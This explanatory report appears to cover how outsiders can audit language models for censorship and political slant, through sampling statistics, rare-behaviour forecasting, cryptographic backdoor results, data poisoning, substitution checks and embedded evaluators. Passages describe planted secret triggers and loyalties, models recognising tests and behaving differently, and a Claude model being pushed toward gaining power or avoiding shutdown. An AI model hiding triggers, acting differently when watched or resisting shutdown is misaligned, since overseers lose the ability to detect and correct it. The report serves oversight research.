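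Such a rare tendency can still affect many people. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write that deployed language models receive billions of queries a day. If the tendency affects one answer in 100,000, every billion queries would produce 10,000 affected answers.

Someone also has to grade the 300,000 test answers, and a judge that wrongly flags one ordinary answer in 1,000 will raise about 300 false alarms alongside roughly three real cases. The bound assumes that the prompts are a random sample of what users ask, but outsiders rarely have such a sample. Testing 10,000 rewordings of one question reveals much less than testing 10,000 separate questions.

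Comparing two models takes a different calculation. The number of prompts needed for each is approximately:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the models' true refusal rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which is the chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 8% and 5%, the formula gives about 1,050 prompts per model. A gap as wide as the one between Baichuan's 60% and the American models' 3% or less would be obvious after a couple of dozen prompts.

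Many published comparisons use too few prompts to detect small differences. In Frank's test of the Qwen family, one model refused one of 16 prompts and its successor refused four. If those five refusals were distributed at random among the 32 answers, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time. The newest models refused none of the 16 prompts, which is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to 17%.

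Testing many subjects can produce false findings by chance. An auditor who compares two identical models on 200 subjects, at the usual 5% significance level, should expect about ten. Auditors can guard against this by treating the first round as a search and retesting whatever they find with new prompts.

### Searching for a suspected subject

Auditors need far fewer prompts if they know which subjects to test. Suppose one question in 50,000 concerns a particular protest, and a model evades half of those questions. Evasions then occur on one random prompt in 100,000, so finding one by random sampling could take 300,000 prompts. An auditor who asks five questions about the protest, each with an even chance of being evaded, has a 97% chance of seeing at least one evasion. Checking 200 suspected subjects this way takes 1,000 prompts.

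This works only if the protest is on the list. It also assumes that the model's evasion depends only on the subject. If the model evades only when the system prompt places the user in a certain country, it may answer all five questions frankly. The crawler and the crosscoder can suggest subjects that an auditor would not have listed, but each also misses some subjects.

Some auditors use software to search for prompts likely to produce a behaviour, or fine-tune the model to bring it out. Jones and colleagues warn that these methods may find behaviour too rare to occur in practice, or miss common behaviour because the software searched among the wrong kinds of input. A targeted search also gives no estimate of how often ordinary users will encounter the behaviour. To estimate that, the auditor needs to know how often users raise the subject.

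### Forecasting from a small sample

Jones and colleagues get more information out of a small sample by measuring probabilities instead of counting hits. A model that refuses a request every time in a test may still have a one-in-10,000 chance of complying. They estimate this chance for each query, then examine how the highest value in the sample grows as they add queries. In their experiments it roughly followed this rule:

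−ln Q(n) ≈ C × n⁻ᵏ

Q(n) is the probability of the behaviour that only the top one in *n* queries reaches, and *C* and *k* are constants estimated from the ten highest values in the sample. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln Q by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 0.1% chance of producing the behaviour and the worst of 1,000 has a 1% chance. Then −ln Q falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Another fall of a third, to 3.1, gives a forecast of about 4.6% for the worst of 10,000 queries, and one more gives about 13% for the worst of 100,000.

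The researchers tested this on requests for help making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 requests for each substance and used samples of 100 to 1,000 to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. They underestimated it 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous error because it makes a model look safer than it is. A simpler statistical method underestimated it 72% of the time.

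Jones and colleagues also generated 100,000 system prompts that gave a Claude model different jobs and personalities. Using the same method, they forecast fairly accurately how far the worst of these prompts would push the model towards choices such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. This experiment used multiple-choice questions, and the model might behave differently when writing freely.

An auditor could try the method on censorship by measuring how likely a model is to begin a stock refusal or repeat a slogan. But Jones and colleagues did not test political subjects, and their forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as they had sampled. They also assumed that later queries would be of the same kind as the sample. A trigger that depends on one rare name is hard for any such forecast to catch, because prompts without the name may provide no evidence of what happens when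 it appears.

### Planted behaviour that no efficient test can find

A larger budget would ease the sampling problems, but some limits do not depend on budget. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant behaviour that no efficient test of the model's outputs can detect. An efficient test is, roughly, one that somebody could finish running. The assumptions are that certain mathematical problems would take any computer impractically long to solve, and much of the encryption on the internet depends on similar ones.

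This result applies to any machine learning model when the tester sees only its outputs. A stronger version holds even if the tester also has the weights and the training data, but the proof covers only certain specialised training methods that developers do not use for large language models.

The proofs concern what a malicious developer could do by building a secret trigger into a model, so they are not evidence that anyone has done it. Covert promotion, like the secret loyalty that Lamerton and Roger planted, fits this scenario better than ordinary censorship does. An auditor therefore can't certify that a model has no hidden behaviour, but can still test how it answers questions about Tiananmen.

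Someone who can only tamper with a model's training examples has less power than the developer. As Kaneko (2026) notes in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, the model must learn from those examples which inputs should trigger the planted behaviour. If ordinary training can learn this rule, an investigator with the weights and as many labelled examples can learn it the same way. If the rule is too hard to learn, the tampering fails. In experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the attacker's and investigator's success rose together, and neither did better than chance when the rule was deliberately made unlearnable.

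The investigator needs examples of inputs that trigger the behaviour, and anyone who has those already knows that something is wrong. Kaneko's proof therefore concerns identifying the trigger and does not help an auditor discover that one exists. It also does not cover a developer who alters the weights directly.

### Four kinds of access

Casper and colleagues argue that an audit's reliability depends heavily on what the auditor can examine. Besides black-box and white-box access, they describe "outside-the-box" access to things such as training data, documentation and the results of internal tests. For suppression and promotion, the main possibilities compare as follows:

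| Access | What an outsider can learn | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Company's API | How often the service refuses or slants its answers | Whether the weights, the prompt or a filter is responsible |
| Weights | Whether the tendency persists without the service, and whether the model holds withheld facts | Who caused the tendency, and why |
| Training data | Which documents or example answers could have taught it | Why the developer chose them |
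| Presence in the company | Instructions to raters, saved versions of the model, staff's explanations | Anything the company excludes or redacts |

An API (application programming interface) lets other software send requests to a company's model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least this much access, because it yields evidence about the system people actually use and works regardless of the system's internal design. Casper and colleagues agree that tests run through an API are useful but consider them insufficient, partly because a company that knows the test questions can correct its model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem.

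The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because the minimum access needed for an audit may still be insufficient. Auditors can use an API to show that a service refuses to discuss a massacre, but not to show that downloaded copies of the model will also refuse.

A developer can give auditors white-box access without giving away the weights. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors can run any process on a model, including fine-tuning, but can't copy it. An outside group could then look for a political direction in a closed model, or train it on honest answers and see which facts appear.

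Access to the training data would let auditors search a commercial dataset for copied state media, as Waight and colleagues did with a public one, or count refusals on each subject in the example answers. But screening can't guarantee that a dataset is clean. Experiments in 2026 found that harmful training data can pass such checks and still give a model an unwanted tendency.

### Is the API still serving the same model?

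*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes the results of black-box audits as guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, but this holds only while the company keeps serving the model that the auditor tested. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines cases in which a provider secretly replaces the advertised model. The provider might use a compressed version, send only some requests to the substitute, or recognise standard test questions and answer those with the real model. Asking a chatbot which model it is does little to reveal a substitution, since the provider can train the substitute to give the expected name.

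Statistical tests compare a service's answers with what the genuine model would write, but honest providers also differ from one another because they run the same model with different software and settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) first allows for these differences by estimating the service's effective temperature, or how random its word choices are. It then counts the responses that the genuine model would still have been unlikely to produce. The test kept false alarms within its limit on all 26 honest services examined. When a provider sent 10% of requests to another model, the test detected it within a few hundred requests. This cost cents in API charges and took a few minutes of computing. The auditor scores the responses locally, which presumably requires a copy of the genuine model, so the method suits open-weight models best.

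A service that diverted only questions about one protest would be much harder to catch. If such questions made up one request in 50,000, a test with 300 ordinary requests would have less than a 1% chance of including one. The auditor would have to add the sensitive questions to the identity test.

Cryptography offers a stronger check. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how a provider can commit to a particular model and then prove that this model produced each response. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the prototype's overhead as 70 to 95 times. With that much overhead, providers are more likely to use the method for spot checks than for every conversation.

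A valid proof would show which model answered, but not whether that model was censored. The method would be most useful alongside an audit. If an evaluator examined a closed model inside the company and published the matching commitment, users could later check that they were getting the same version.

### Evaluators inside the company

Until recently, outside evaluators of closed models worked mostly through an API. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement (METR, 2026). OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. An auditor of censorship could use the same materials to check whether the model's reasoning contained facts missing from its answers, and perhaps whether safeguards caused its refusals. OpenAI's communications and legal team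 had to approve METR's published account.

Anthropic announced a closer arrangement on 15 October 2026. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, so it gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish their conclusions. Six METR employees received workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

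That power soon made a difference. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, not political slant. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing confidential information that could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

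An audit of political slant could run into the same problem. Instructions to raters are also confidential, and a company might redact one that told raters to prefer evasive answers about a leader. Readers would then have to take the evaluator's word for what the instruction meant. If the evaluator had METR's disclosure rights, readers would at least know that the conclusion rested on evidence they could not see.

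OpenAI followed in November with four outside groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for matters such as scope, discussions with employees, disputes and publication. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months and has secured the right to describe publicly the conditions and limits of its work (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's internal tests detect behaviours such as deception and manipulation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR reported that the pilot was much more restrictive (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

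Apollo Research will look for models that try to subvert their own or their successors' controls, so it might not notice a slanted account of a protest. But its case for working inside companies also applies to slant. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), it criticises testing only the final version of a model shortly before release, partly because models may recognise a test. Højmark and colleagues' experiments with o3 suggest why a model trained to please graders might then behave differently. Access to earlier versions would also help explain where a slant came from, because an evaluator could ask every saved version the same political questions, find the training stage at which the answers changed, and read the instructions and examples used in that stage.

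Even an evaluator inside the company may not learn the motive for a slant. The decision may predate the records, or the staff who made it may have left. If the slant came from text that censors had shaped before the company collected it, the company may never have decided to slant the model.

### Published behaviour specifications

Several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, publish documents describing how their models should behave. An auditor can therefore compare a model's behavior against its developer's document as well as against rival models.

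Claude Sonnet 4 would write flyers against Donald Trump but not Xi Jinping. If a published specification required the model to treat political figures alike, this difference would violate it, however other models behaved. An auditor could establish the violation without deciding what a perfectly neutral model would do. The violation would also be some evidence that the difference was accidental, since the developer had publicly committed to something else, although a company could publish one policy and train on another.

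Comparing a model with its developer's specification shows only whether the company kept its promises, so readers still have to judge the promises themselves. A promise to handle sensitive subjects "with care" rules out almost nothing. A developer could also write the slant into the specification. If a Chinese company's specification repeated its legal duty to uphold core socialist values, its model could follow the specification perfectly by giving the official account of every protest.

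### Disclosure as a condition of sale

Governments can also demand information as customers. In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Under the neutrality principle, developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

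*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) tells agencies how to apply the order. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing. Every seller of a language model must provide an acceptable use policy, the developer's summary documents about the model, user guidance and a way to report biased outputs. These would rarely reveal a subtle slant in the model.

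Agencies may ask for much more where they think the use requires it, including system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, and the results of bias tests, such as matched pairs of political prompts. They can also ask about training done abroad and about changes made to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government. That last item would cover a model adjusted to satisfy Chinese regulators but not one adjusted to fit the US federal government's idea of neutrality, though the other items might bring the latter to light.

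Whether a model violates the principle of neutrality depends on intent, which outsiders can rarely establish from the model's answers. Vought still advises agencies to avoid requiring access to model weights where possible, so they will rely largely on what sellers tell them. Agencies have some leverage, because they can cancel the contract if the seller refuses to correct a breach.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists that requirement as in force. In a May 2026 purchasing letter, the Department of Energy (2026) reminds its staff that agencies must enforce both principles when they buy language models. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the Office extends it.

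The contract rules do not apply to national security systems or to models that an agency obtains free under an open-source licence. Vought recommends that agencies check the free models for compliance with the principles before using them, which is easier because the agency usually has the weights.
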